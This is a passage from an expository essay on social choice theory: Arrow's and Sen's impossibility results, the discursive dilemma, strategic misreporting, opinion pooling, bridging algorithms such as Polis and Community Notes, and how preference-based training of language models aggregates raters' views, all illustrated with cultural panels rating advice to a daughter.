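- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of two replies depends only on how the panels rank those two.

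Arrow proved that when there are three or more replies, no rule meets all five conditions.

A short argument proves the special case of three panels and a rule that treats all panels alike and all replies alike. Under independence, such a rule can compare two replies only by counting how many panels prefer each, so it must handle every two-to-one split in the same way. If the majority prevails, the table above produces a cycle, and if the minority prevails, it produces the same cycle in reverse. The only other option is to count a two-to-one split as a tie. Suppose then that the panels rank the replies A, B, C; A, C, B; and B, A, C. A ties with B, and B ties with C, so A must tie with C, yet all three panels prefer A to C. Arrow's own result is stronger because it doesn't assume that the rule is even-handed, only that there is no dictator.

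Independence is the most disputed condition. The Borda count, a voting method that gives points for each place in a ranking, breaks it. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, the original five rankings give A 11 points, B 10 and C 9. If P1 and P2 move staying above delay, B rises to 12 and A still has 11. The verdict changes from leaving to staying, although no panel has changed its mind about leaving versus staying. This can be defended, even though it looks arbitrary, because a panel that puts delay between leaving and staying may be showing that it sees a wide gap between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as surprising how little anyone has written to justify imposing independence at all.

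Arrow's theorem also concerns rankings only. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, so his rules ignore how strongly people prefer things. Amartya Sen later showed that measuring each person's strength of preference does not remove the impossibility unless the strengths can also be compared between people. Averages and the worst-off rule avoid the impossibility because they compare ratings across panels, and they are only as trustworthy as those comparisons. With an odd number of raters, ranking the replies by their median (middle) grade meets versions of all five conditions restated for grades. But if raters have very different thresholds for awarding a grade, a similar impossibility holds. In a 2012 interview, Arrow accepted that his theorem did not cover letting voters call candidates good or bad.

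The panels can also avoid a cycle if they see the options in a similar way. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black considered options arranged along a line, such as low, medium and high taxes, and voters who like an option less the further it lies from their favourite. With an odd number of such voters, majority voting never produces a cycle. Staying, delaying and leaving seem to form such a line, with delay in the middle, but P3 ranks delay last. If P3 came to see delay as lying between staying and leaving and ranked it second, the cycle in the table would disappear and the majority would put delay first. There is some evidence that discussion can bring people closer to this pattern, so it may be worth letting the panels talk before they rank the options, even if none of them gives up its favourite.

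### A rubric that contradicts itself

Evaluators often check each reply against written criteria instead of ranking replies. Suppose that under a rubric, a reply is good if it respects both the parent and the asker, and not good otherwise. Three panels apply this rubric to one reply.

| Panel | Respects the parent? | Respects the asker? | Good reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
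| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every panel applies the rubric correctly, but a majority accepts each criterion and a majority rejects the reply. Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) retell a case in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. One majority finds that there was a valid contract and another finds that the defendant's behaviour breached it, but only one judge finds the defendant liable. List and Pettit call the general problem the *discursive dilemma*.

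The conflict can be even sharper with three criteria. In another of their examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. The case for buying it has three premises: the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different premise, so all three vote against the device, even though a majority accepts each premise. A reply could likewise pass a rubric with three criteria even though every panel thinks it is bad.

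More raters don't necessarily help. Suppose each rater has a 0.6 probability of accepting each of two criteria, independently. In a large group, a majority will almost certainly accept each criterion, but only about 36 per cent of raters will accept both and so call the reply good. As the group grows, this conflict becomes nearly certain for any probability between 0.5 and about 0.71. In practice, raters who accept one criterion tend to accept the other, which makes the conflict less likely.

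### Two theorems about linked judgements

List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Their theorem applies when the questions include at least two separate propositions, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. No rule that meets three conditions can then guarantee collective judgements that are complete (a yes or no to everything), consistent, and closed under logic, so that the group accepts whatever follows from what it accepts. *Universal domain* means that the rule handles any combination of individual judgements that are themselves complete, consistent and closed. *Anonymity* means that it does not matter who holds which view. *Systematicity* means that two propositions with exactly the same supporters get the same collective answer.

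The rubric shows why. Two panels accept each of three claims: "it respects the parent", "it respects the asker", and "it does not do both". Under anonymity and systematicity, the group must answer all three alike. Accepting them all is contradictory, and rejecting them all means accepting that the reply does both while denying that it respects the parent. The argument does not depend on majority voting, so raising the threshold to three quarters would not help. Their companion paper, *Aggregating sets of judgments: two impossibility results compared*, finds that this theorem and Arrow's are related but that neither follows trivially from the other.

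Many rubrics use scores instead of yes and no. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, extend the impossibility to these. Their theorem covers problems in which at least three items are linked so tightly that a set of scores can be inconsistent even though any two of the scores are compatible. For such problems, no rule meets all six of these conditions:

1. It accepts any consistent scores from the panels.
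2. The collective scores are consistent.
3. It treats the panels alike.
4. If the panels split into two camps, each united behind its own complete set of scores, and one camp's set wins, the same camp would also win if the two camps swapped sets.
5. The collective score for an item depends only on the panels' scores for that item.
6. If a panel changes its scores to match the collective ones, the collective scores stay the same.

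Unlike List and Pettit's systematicity, these conditions allow a rule to treat the criteria differently from the overall score, but the impossibility still holds. Suppose the overall score is the lower of two criterion scores, and three panels give 5 and 4, 5 and 2, and 1 and 4. Their overall scores are 4, 2 and 1. The median criterion scores are 5 and 4, which imply an overall score of 4, but the median overall score is 2. With averages, the criterion scores imply an overall score of 3.33, but the average overall score is 2.33.

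If the overall score is instead the mean of the criterion scores, averaging always gives consistent results and breaks only the sixth condition. For example, when half the panels give 2 and half give 4, the average is 3, but if one panel moves from 2 to 3, the average rises above 3. This matters because it is connected with the incentive to exaggerate.

Dietrich and List also describe a case in which larger groups would remove the inconsistency. If each item has a true value, and the raters judge it independently and are more likely than not to avoid erring in either direction, the medians converge on the true values as the group grows, and the true values are consistent. They call these assumptions very unrealistic. Judgements about the quality of a care home might come somewhat close, but people dispute whether there is a true answer about what daughters owe their mothers.

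### Ways out of the dilemma

| Procedure | Result for the reply in the rubric | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the criteria and derive the verdict | Good | The majority's overall verdict |
| Vote on the overall verdict only | Not good | Collective answers on the criteria |
| Find the closest consistent set of answers | A tie between accepting and rejecting | Deciding each question by the answers to it |
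| Accept only what nearly everybody accepts | No verdict | An answer to every question |

**Voting on the criteria** gives the synthesiser reasons to offer. It works best when everybody agrees which questions come first, but List and Pettit point out that one person's premise may be another's conclusion. For example, P4 might see at once that a reply is bad and infer that it must be disrespectful to the mother. The same judgements could produce a different verdict if the group chose different premises.

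**Voting on the overall verdict** follows what most panels think of the reply, and may be enough for a moderator who only has to decide whether a post stays up. But Panels 2 and 3 reject this reply for opposite reasons, so the synthesiser could not write an explanation that both accept, and the daughter would not learn how to improve on the advice.

**Minimising distance** means choosing the consistent set of answers that requires the fewest changes to what the panels said. In the example, adopting Panel 1's answers requires four changes, two to each of the other panels' answers. Adopting Panel 2's or Panel 3's answers also requires four, and rejecting everything requires five. The three panels' sets of answers therefore tie, with one accepting the reply and two rejecting it. If a change to the overall verdict counts double, the group rejects the reply, and if it counts half, the group accepts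 it. Because the distance measure determines how much weight each answer gets, the synthesiser should publish which measure was used.

**Leaving some questions undecided** is the safest procedure, but it often produces no answers. List and Pettit cite a theorem that with *k* linked questions, the accepted answers are always consistent if each has the support of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the group. For the rubric *k* is 3, so an answer needs more than two thirds. Fewer than a third of the panels then oppose each accepted answer, so at least one panel agrees with all of them, and because that panel's answers are consistent, the group's are too. In the example, more than two thirds means all three panels, and they don't all agree on any answer, so the group decides nothing. List and Pettit say that in most situations such a group would be in "a state of suspended animation".

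A group could also appoint somebody to settle conflicts, but this breaks anonymity. A synthesiser that smooths over a contradiction in its summary is settling the conflict without being appointed, and its default may then decide the case.

Voting on the criteria seems best for advice to the daughter, because she needs the reasons. But the synthesiser should tell her that most panels disagreed with the result. If *every* panel rejects the reply, recommending it on the basis of the criteria is hard to justify.

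### When each culture decides its own affairs

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, showed that letting individuals decide what concerns only themselves can conflict with a unanimous preference. His best-known example, which Econlib retells, uses the novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and ends in a cycle. The same structure can arise between cultures, so letting each culture decide what concerns only itself would not always avoid these conflicts.

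Suppose a publisher of family advice has an article that recommends care homes. It can publish the article only in P4's country (*x*), only in P1's country (*y*), or nowhere (*z*). P4 likes *z* best. Failing that, P4 would rather have its own families read the article, since they would ignore it, than P1's families, who might follow it. So P4 ranks the options *z*, *x*, *y*. P1 thinks the article is useful everywhere, and most of all in P4's country, where daughters rarely hear such advice, so P1 ranks them *x*, *y*, *z*.

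Options *x* and *z* differ only in what happens in P4's country, so P4 should decide between them, and it prefers *z*. Likewise, *y* and *z* differ only in P1's country, and P1 prefers *y*. But both panels prefer *x* to *y*. The collective ranking then puts *x* above *y*, *y* above *z* and *z* above *x*. If each country makes its own decision, the result is *y*, which both panels consider worse than *x*.

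Sen's theorem says that no rule can at once handle every combination of preferences, respect unanimity and give at least two parties the final say over even one pair of options each. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* finds a version of the same conflict in Philip Pettit's account of freedom, and expresses doubt that limiting the preferences a rule must handle is an easy way out. Mapping Ignorance reports a result by the philosopher Hun Chung that the conflict can return even when the theory allows for people who understand the same events differently, as members of different cultures often do.

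In the publisher's case, the unanimous preference is the weaker claim. P4 prefers *x* because its families would ignore the article, and P1 prefers *x* because those families might follow it. They cannot both be right, so the unanimity is spurious in Mongin's sense, and the publisher has good reason to let each country decide. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tests whether AI agents avoid an option when every stakeholder prefers another and every relevant authority permits that other option. It argues that no paradox like Sen's can occur under those two conditions. P4's country would not permit the article, so the shared preference for *x* would not bind the publisher.

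### Delegations that misreport

The theorems so far assume that the panels answer honestly. People in an anonymous survey have little reason not to, but delegations negotiating an international guideline often know which rule will apply and what the others want. On the original ratings, averaging selects reply A, which P5 rates 2. P5 prefers C, which it rates 4. If P5 reports a 1 for A and a 5 for C, C wins with an average of 3.6 to A's 3.4. P3, which likes C least, can respond by lowering its rating of C from 3 to 1. A then wins again, but the averages no longer reflect what the panels actually think.

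In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that this problem affects every rule that selects one winner from voters' rankings, provided at least three options can win and no single voter always gets their way. Under any such rule, a voter can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking. *Social Choice Theory in HOL* (Nipkow, 2009) gives a formalised proof that derives the theorem as a corollary of Arrow's.

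Dietrich and List show that, for linked scores, a rule that leaves no room for manipulation must meet their fifth and sixth conditions. No rule meets all six, so any rule that meets the first four leaves room for manipulation in at least one case. On a single item, the median leaves no room for manipulation by their definition. A panel that thinks the median is too low has already given a score above it, so raising that score doesn't change the median.

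This protection does not cover the choice between replies. Suppose three panels grade the first reply 4, 5 and 2, and the second 5, 3 and 1. The medians are 4 and 3, so the first reply wins. But the first panel prefers the second reply, which it graded 5. If it lowers its grade for the first reply from 4 to 1, that reply's median falls to 2 and the second reply wins. Voting on criteria can be manipulated in a similar way. Panel 2 in the rubric wants the reply to fail, and it can make that happen by also claiming that the reply disrespects the parent.

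According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Borda is said to have replied to this objection that his scheme was meant for honest people. Ramon Lull and Nicholas of Cusa, two medieval writers who proposed similar methods, recommended oaths to tell the truth. Dietrich and List note that whether people use an opportunity to manipulate depends on how much they know about the others' judgements and whether they care about truthfulness. An organiser can limit this knowledge by collecting all the delegations' positions before sharing any of them. The organiser can also compare a delegation's position with a survey of the people it represents, though a gap between the two does not prove bad faith.

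### Choosing the rule

Somebody has to choose the rule, and the panels may also disagree about which one to use. On the original ratings, equal averages select A, population weights select B, and the worst-off rule selects C. If the panels judge a rule by the reply it produces, P1 will want the average and P4 will want population weights. They could vote on the rule, but they would need a rule for that vote, and so on without end.

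Using the rules to choose between the rules does not help here, because each rule selects itself. Exactly one rule selects each reply, so the panels rate the three rules just as they rated the three replies. Koray and Slinko's *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* gives an example with 19 voters in which four well-known types of voting rule select four different candidates, and each rule also selects itself.

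A rule can fail this test. In another of their examples, two voters rank five options in the order a, b, c, d, e, and the third ranks them e, b, c, d, a. The Borda count selects b, which everybody ranks second, while a dictatorship of the first voter would select a. Two of the three voters prefer a to b, so they prefer the dictatorship to the Borda count, and a Borda count between the two rules selects the dictatorship.

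Koray (2000), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, called a rule universally self-selective if it selects itself against every finite set of rival rules, whatever the voters' rankings. He considered only rules that treat all options alike and select any option that everybody ranks first. When there are three or more options, dictatorships are the only such rules that are universally self-selective.

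Like Arrow's theorem, this one concerns rankings. If the panels' ratings are comparable, the highest-average rule always selects itself, because no rival rule can produce a reply with a higher average. The worst-off rule selects itself for a similar reason. So with ratings the test is easy to pass, and it doesn't help a synthesiser choose between these two rules.

Koray and Slinko argue that Koray's test is too strict because it includes absurd rival rules that no society would consider. They introduce a "constitution" that excludes some rules from the start, such as those that may select an option when everybody prefers another. Few more rules pass the test as a result. A rule that selects itself against a sufficiently varied set of the remaining rules must be either a dictatorship or a strange reversal of one, which takes the options that survive the unanimity test and selects the one a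 particular voter likes least. Koray and Slinko say that the reversed rule gives nobody an unfair advantage, but five delegations seem unlikely to adopt it.

A constitutional agreement in the ordinary sense is a better answer to the regress, because the parties can judge rules by something other than their results. Koray and Slinko mention work by Nicolas Houy in which voters care about the rules themselves and may reject a dictatorship that would benefit them. It also helps if the panels agree on a rule before anyone has rated a reply. In Koray's framework, voters rank rules by their outcomes because they know one another's preferences. Panels that agree early would know less about which rule favours them, though they could still guess.

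The panels may still disagree about procedure. One culture may expect elders to settle a family matter, another may expect a vote, and a third may want to talk until nobody objects. No theorem can end that disagreement. It ends when the parties actually agree or somebody with authority decides, and a synthesiser should report which happened.

### Saying which condition gives way

The theorems show that no synthesiser can promise to satisfy every panel equally and still give a coherent verdict whatever judgements come in. Some verdicts can still be fair. The original rankings of the five panels, for example, contain no cycle. But a synthesiser that makes this promise is breaking some condition and should say which one. If it averages, it assumes that a point means the same in every panel, and it rewards exaggeration. If it lets each country decide for itself, it may pass over an option that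 everybody prefers. If it reports only that it has "balanced all perspectives", readers can't tell which condition it broke, and the condition may differ each time. For the reply in the rubric, an honest note would be: "Two of the three panels judged this reply bad. We approved it because most panels accepted each criterion, and we had agreed to base the verdict on the criteria."

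## Choosing a rule for combining the judgements

Somebody who accepts that no rule is perfect still has to pick one. The table shows how the main candidates score the three replies on the original ratings. (All calculations with the panels are illustrations.)

| Rule | A: leave | B: stay | C: delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | **3.6** | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Borda count, one point for each reply ranked lower | **6** | 5 | 4 |
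| Majority contests won | **2** | 1 | 0 |
| Average with weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 | 2.9 | **4.0** | 3.6 |
| Lowest rating | 1 | 1 | **3** |
| Product of the ratings | 250 | 100 | **432** |

For reply A, for example, the weighted average is 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 2.9.

The **average** counts a point the same whoever gains or loses it. Compared with delay, leaving (A) gives P1, P2 and P3 two more points each, while P4 loses three and P5 loses two, so A wins by one point in total. The average is easiest to defend when a synthesiser makes many similar decisions, such as scoring thousands of replies, because a panel that loses on one may win on the next, but it is harder to defend if P4 loses every time.

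**Majority voting** gives each panel one vote on each pair of replies. A beats both B and C by three to two, and would still win if P1, P2 and P3 preferred it only slightly and P4 found it appalling. The rule suits panels whose ratings are not comparable, provided the same two panels aren't always in the minority. The **Borda count** picks the reply with the best average rank. It works well on a fixed shortlist of clearly different options, but badly if somebody can add options to the list.

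The **weights** in the table, which could reflect population or stakes, give P4 and P5 a combined 60 per cent. If the other three panels split the rest equally, A wins when P4 and P5 together have less than about 44 per cent, C wins between about 44 and 50 per cent, and B wins above 50 per cent. Equal weights give P4 and P5 40 per cent, so a modest change from equal weights is enough to change the verdict.

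Comparing replies by their **lowest rating** selects C, on the principle that nobody should have to accept advice they consider bad. This rule ignores every rating above the minimum, so a reply that four panels rated 5 and the fifth rated 2 would still lose to C. That is a major drawback when choosing a restaurant, but it may be acceptable when a bad outcome is serious and the losing side can't leave.

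With a **product**, equal proportional changes count equally, so raising one panel's rating from 1 to 2 has the same effect as raising another's from 2 to 4. Very low ratings pull the result down sharply, but the lowest one does not decide it alone. The ratings must be on a scale with a meaningful zero.

The average, the product and the lowest rating all belong to one family, which Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, apply to approval rates. For five equally weighted panels with ratings *u*₁ to *u*₅, it is

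*M* = [(*u*₁ᵖ + … + *u*₅ᵖ) / 5]^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. It approaches the fifth root of the ratings' product as *p* approaches 0, and the lowest rating as *p* falls towards minus infinity. Reply A scores highest until *p* falls to about 0.6, and reply C scores highest at every lower value. A slight dislike of unequal ratings is enough to change the advice from leaving (A) to delaying (C). Reply B does not score highest at any *p* up to 1 unless the weights are unequal.

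A *p* of 0 or less seems right for advice that one family will follow once, because no later decision will make up for a very bad result. The average is the better starting point for scoring a model on thousands of questions.

### Pooling beliefs about facts

These rules are the wrong tools for deciding how good the mother's professional care would be, because that question has a correct answer. The panels can only give probabilities for it. For example, P1 might put the chance of good care at 0.9, while P5 still puts it at 0.25.

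**Linear pooling** takes a weighted average of the panels' probabilities, which with equal weights is (0.9 + 0.25)/2 = 0.575. **Geometric pooling** raises each panel's probability of good care to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. It does the same for bad care, then rescales the two products so that they add up to 1. With equal weights, the products are √(0.9 × 0.25) = 0.474 for good care and √(0.1 × 0.75) = 0.274 for bad care, so the pooled chance of good care is 0.474/(0.474 + 0.274) = 0.63.

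The methods differ most clearly when new evidence arrives. Suppose an inspector writes a favourable report, which is three times as likely if the care is good as if it is not. If both panels update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and the synthesiser then pools them linearly, the pooled chance that the care is good is 0.73. If the synthesiser pools first and then updates, it is 0.80. With geometric pooling, it is 0.84 in either order. But geometric pooling gives every panel a veto, because the pooled chance is zero if any one panel puts the chance at exactly zero.

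Linear pooling can also preserve an agreement that rests on two opposite mistakes. In *Confidence, consensus and aggregation*, Hill (2023) imagines Laura and Ray judging whether an interest rate will have only a limited effect on two sectors. Laura puts the chance at 0.9 for labour and 0.1 for real estate, and Ray says the reverse. Both put the chance of a limited effect on *both* sectors at 0.09, and a linear pool keeps that figure whatever the weights. With equal weights, it also puts the chance at 0.5 for each sector. Hill calls the agreement spurious, as Mongin called shared preferences without shared reasons. The figures are consistent with Laura and Ray both thinking the sectors are independent (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). If they do, pooling their probabilities for all four combinations of outcomes geometrically, with equal weights, gives a 0.25 chance of a limited effect on both sectors, which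 is the result of treating the sectors as independent with a chance of 0.5 each.

Neither method gives a more confident result when people agree. If two panels start from even odds, collect separate evidence and each arrive at 0.8, both methods return 0.8, although the combined evidence supports 0.94. Multiplying the odds (4 to 1 twice, so 16 to 1) gives the right answer here, but it would count the same evidence twice if one panel had learned its view from the other. This is a real danger with cultures, which can share views through common ancestry or borrowing (Galton's problem). *Opinion Pooling*, a survey book, also discusses imprecise probabilities, which in this case might mean reporting a range from 0.25 to 0.9 and stating that the answer is unknown.

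For the daughter, geometric pooling seems slightly better as long as nobody claims certainty, because she may receive more evidence later. If P5 accepts the pooled figure of 0.63, its rating of A rises from 2 to 3.5, which raises A's average to 3.9. The lowest-rating rule still selects C, because P4's rating of A stays at 1.

### How bridging rules work

A *bridging rule* rewards approval from groups that usually disagree. Online platforms use such rules to rank large numbers of short statements, where a simple vote would let the biggest group fill the top of the list.

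On Polis, a platform for public consultations, participants submit comments on a policy question and vote on one another's. Blair and colleagues describe how its software finds the groups. It fills gaps in the table of votes with each comment's average, compresses the table to two dimensions, and sorts participants into clusters that voted alike. Nobody has to name their party or culture. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, each comment's score is then the product, over all groups, of

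(number who agreed + 1) / (number who voted + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 keep the estimate at one half for a group that hasn't voted and stop a handful of votes from producing a 0 or a 1.

Suppose two groups cast 100 votes each and a third casts 10. If everyone in the large groups agrees with a comment and nobody in the small one does, the comment has 95 per cent approval overall but scores only (101/102)² × 1/12 = 0.08. A comment that wins 75, 75 and 8 votes has 75 per cent approval overall but scores 0.42. The Computational Democracy Project intends the second comment to rank higher, as a defence against the tyranny of the majority.

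Remesh, another platform, uses the lowest approval rate instead of the product, usually across groups that the organisers name beforehand. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) applies this rule to statements from Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. Polis therefore resembles the product rule in the table and Remesh the lowest-rating rule, but Blair and colleagues found that they also favour different splits of support between groups of unequal size. Suppose 60 people approve of a statement in a population split into groups of 70 and 30. Remesh's score is highest if both groups approve at the same rate of 60 per cent, which means 42 people from the large group and 18 from the small one. Polis's score is highest if 30 people from each group approve, which means everybody in the small group and fewer than half of the large one.

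How people are grouped matters just as much. In survey votes on the 2007 French presidential election, 47 per cent approved of François Bayrou, a centrist, but the Polis method ranked him 11th of 12 candidates because of how it clustered the voters. The method also works poorly when votes are missing. Blair and colleagues hid votes from complete data and recalculated the ranking. When they imitated the way Polis chooses which comments to show, and left only a small share of the votes visible, the new ranking tended to correlate negatively with the true one. In the typical Polis conversation they had access to, participants had cast only about 15 per cent of the possible votes.

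To score a comment without relying on one set of groups, they take each of the other comments in turn and split the participants into those who approve of it and those who don't. They score the first comment on each split and average the scores. In their tests, the rankings stayed much steadier as votes went missing.

This bridging rule can be tried on the five panels by treating each panel as one voter who approves of any reply it rates 4 or higher, and scoring each split by the lower of the two approval rates. Reply B wins with a score of 1/3, against 1/6 for A and 0 for C. B does well because P3, which likes leaving best, also approves of staying. But if a rating of 3 counts as approval, every panel approves of C, and C gets the highest possible score, 1. Whether a bridging rule favours the compromise can therefore depend on the minimum rating that counts as approval.

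### The model behind Community Notes

Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X, doesn't sort people into groups at all. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, its name at the time, describe the bridging method that replaced a vote in which 84 per cent of raters had to find a note helpful. It predicts rater *u*'s rating of note *n*, which is 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful, as

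*r̂*ᵤₙ = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here *μ* is the general tendency to call notes helpful and *i*ᵤ is how lenient the rater is. The numbers *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the rater and the note on a line of viewpoints, so their product is positive when both are on the same side of zero. The note's score is *i*ₙ alone, which is its helpfulness after allowing for everybody's viewpoint. X publishes a note if *i*ₙ is at least 0.40.

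The computer learns all these numbers from the ratings alone by making the following total as small as possible:

Σ(*r*ᵤₙ − *r̂*ᵤₙ)² + 0.15(*i*ᵤ² + *i*ₙ² + *μ*²) + 0.03(*f*ᵤ² + *f*ₙ²)

The first part measures prediction error. The rest penalizes large values, five times as heavily for helpfulness as for viewpoint, so the model attributes a rating to viewpoint where possible.

Suppose *μ* + *i*ᵤ is 0.5 for every rater, half of the raters are at −1 and half at +1, and each note has many ratings.

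| Ratings from the −1 side | Ratings from the +1 side | *i*ₙ | *f*ₙ | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All helpful | All helpful | 0.50 | 0 | Yes |
| All unhelpful | All helpful | 0 | 0.50 | No |
| None | All helpful | 0.08 | 0.42 | No |

Every rater in the last row liked the note, so it would have passed under the old vote. The ratings only require *i*ₙ and *f*ₙ to add up to 0.5, and the unequal penalties put most of that into the viewpoint term, *f*ₙ.

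### How well bridging performs

Wojcik and colleagues worked for the company, but their survey experiments used random assignment. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by a method of this kind were 41 per cent less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw none. Notes chosen by the old vote reduced agreement by 22 per cent. Republicans found the new selection about ten percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Democrats about three. The 41 per cent figure is probably too high, because the company used the same survey to choose among its candidate methods. A later survey tested the chosen method on new notes, including some with lower scores, and found a reduction of about 26 per cent.

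Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) later examined whether the new rule also changed the raters. In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, they compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from the months before and after the switch in February 2022. Contributors became less clearly divided into two camps, falling from 0.740 to 0.649 on a scale where higher means a cleaner split. But negative ratings rose from 32 to 39 per cent of interactions, and X classified a smaller share of notes as helpful or unhelpful. When ten independent evaluators judged 160 of the notes, those from after the switch scored 28.8 on average and those from before 15.5, but a difference of this size could easily be chance (*p* = 0.155).

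The study's design can't fully support the claim in its title, because the platform and its users were changing at the same time. The results were similar for people who contributed in both periods, so new arrivals are a less likely explanation. Bridging probably weakened partisan voting but also led to fewer verdicts, and nobody has shown that it selected better notes in that comparison.

For cultures, a bigger worry is that the model puts every viewpoint on a single line. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and found that adding a second line improved its predictions of ratings left out of the fitting. They interpret the first line as left against right and the second as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that hardly divided people politically, X had published 71.5 per cent of those that were also neutral on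 the second line, but only 11.7 per cent of those that were most divisive on it. Some of these unpublished notes may be less helpful, and Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether X should have published them.

Five cultures are even less likely to differ on only one issue. P1 and P4 may disagree about duty while P3 and P5 disagree about whether to trust care homes. A model that records only views on duty would not show why it is notable for P3 and P5 to reach the same judgement.

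Small cultures may also have too few raters. X published 7.76 per cent of the notes written in Greek, compared with 10.85 per cent of all notes. Holding the number of ratings per note constant raised the Greek figure to 11.68 per cent, and only Hindi stayed below the overall rate. A shortage of raters, rather than the rule itself, put most small languages at a disadvantage. In a synthesis, recruiting more raters from a small culture may therefore help it more than improving the formula.

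### The charge of blandness

Critics say that a rule that rewards broad approval will favour statements nobody objects to. *Community Notes: Crowd Participation and Dependence on Professional Fact-Checking Across Languages* (2025) argues that bridging prioritises topics users can agree on and may neglect claims that are plainly true or false but contentious.

The objection applies to the daughter's case as well. Suppose a fourth reply was that every family is different and she should follow her heart, and every panel gave it an average rating of 3.4. It would lose to A on the equal-weight average. But its lowest panel rating, 3.4, is higher than C's 3, and the product of its ratings, 454, is higher than C's 432. Both rules that protect minorities would therefore select this reply, even though it gives her no guidance.

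Not every bridging rule picks a platitude in practice. Blair and colleagues applied several to a Polis discussion of Seattle's $15 minimum wage. The rule based on the lower approval rate chose a comment that no business should be able to pay less than a livable wage. That comment plainly takes a side, and 63 per cent of voters approved it. Another rule, which rewards disagreement among a comment's supporters, chose the milder view that something had to be done about inequality and this was "a good if imperfect start".

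Changing what people rate is a better remedy than changing the formula. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) argues that a consensus means more when the issue matters to people, and Blair and colleagues suggest giving less weight to platitudes when measuring how people divide. The synthesiser could ask each panel whether a reply would help the daughter decide, and discard replies that fail this test before applying any rule. If a language model does this screening, somebody should check it. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), an experiment with social media feeds, one ranking method used a model to predict which posts both average Republicans and average Democrats would value. The researchers say they did not systematically validate the model's scores.

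### Training on preferences as a vote

Developers of language models often apply an aggregation rule without having chosen one. In a common form of training from human feedback, raters compare two replies at a time, and the developer fits a score *û* for each reply so that the probability of preferring *a* to *b* is

*e*^*û*(*a*) / (*e*^*û*(*a*) + *e*^*û*(*b*))

The formula assumes that everybody's choices reflect one set of scores. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved what happens when raters want different things. With enough data and pairs drawn evenly, the fitted scores rank the replies by Borda count, which is how often each is preferred to the others on average. On the five panels, A is preferred in 60 per cent of comparisons, B in 50 and C in 40, which matches their Borda points of 6, 5 and 4. A model trained on these comparisons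 would learn to give reply A and tell the daughter to leave.

Their example of the harm this can do is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose mentioning the grants leaves 80 per cent of users one unit worse off and the other 20 per cent ten units better off. The average benefit is −0.8 + 2 = 1.2, so the chatbot should mention them. But four out of five comparisons favour the answer that omits them, so training makes the chatbot leave them out.

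More comparisons would not solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, because comparisons don't record how much people care. The two rankings do agree when individual differences are random and equally spread for every reply, which is a reasonable assumption for careless mistakes but a poor one for cultural disagreement. As a partial remedy, they train the model to predict a range of scores for each reply, where a wide range suggests that people disagree.

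Adding a near-duplicate of one reply can also change which reply wins under the Borda count. This matters for language models because they can write many versions of the same reply. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists this weakness among the failures that training inherits from the rule. Suppose a developer adds reply B′, a slightly clumsier version of B that every panel ranks just below B. The points become 10 for B, 9 for A, 6 for C and 5 for B′, so the model now learns to recommend staying, even though A still beats every other reply in a majority vote. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) shows that standard training is vulnerable to near-duplicates of this kind. It also proves that for every training method of this type, there are populations whose average preferences it gets arbitrarily wrong.

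*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures how much people lose as a result by comparing the best average benefit a model could provide with what a training method achieves in the worst case. No method can guarantee a smaller loss than Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a way of answering that no rival would beat in a majority of comparisons. Standard training does worse. On the original ratings, Nash learning would choose A. If the panels' preferences formed a cycle like Condorcet's, it would choose among the replies at random. The paper's results are worst-case guarantees about average benefit, so they don't show how much is lost with an ordinary model, and a minority can be badly served even when the average is good.

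Other researchers try to protect that minority. In MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method, the developer trains a separate scoring model for each group, then trains the language model to make the lowest group's average score as high as possible. The resulting model may vary its answers instead of always giving the same one. With the five panels, always recommending delay gives every panel an average of at least 3. Recommending delay four times in five and recommending leaving the fifth time raises that minimum to 3.4, the highest any mixture can achieve. This improves the lowest average over many conversations, but each daughter still receives only one answer.

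*MPO* (2025) reports that training for several competing goals is unstable and that the extra scoring models add a lot of computation. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) finds that the max-min method performs much worse when some groups supply much less data than others. This matters because the rule depends on the score of the worst-off group, and a small culture may well be both the worst off and the least accurately measured. The paper proposes using all the data to learn what the groups have in common, which outperformed the max-min method in almost all of its experiments.

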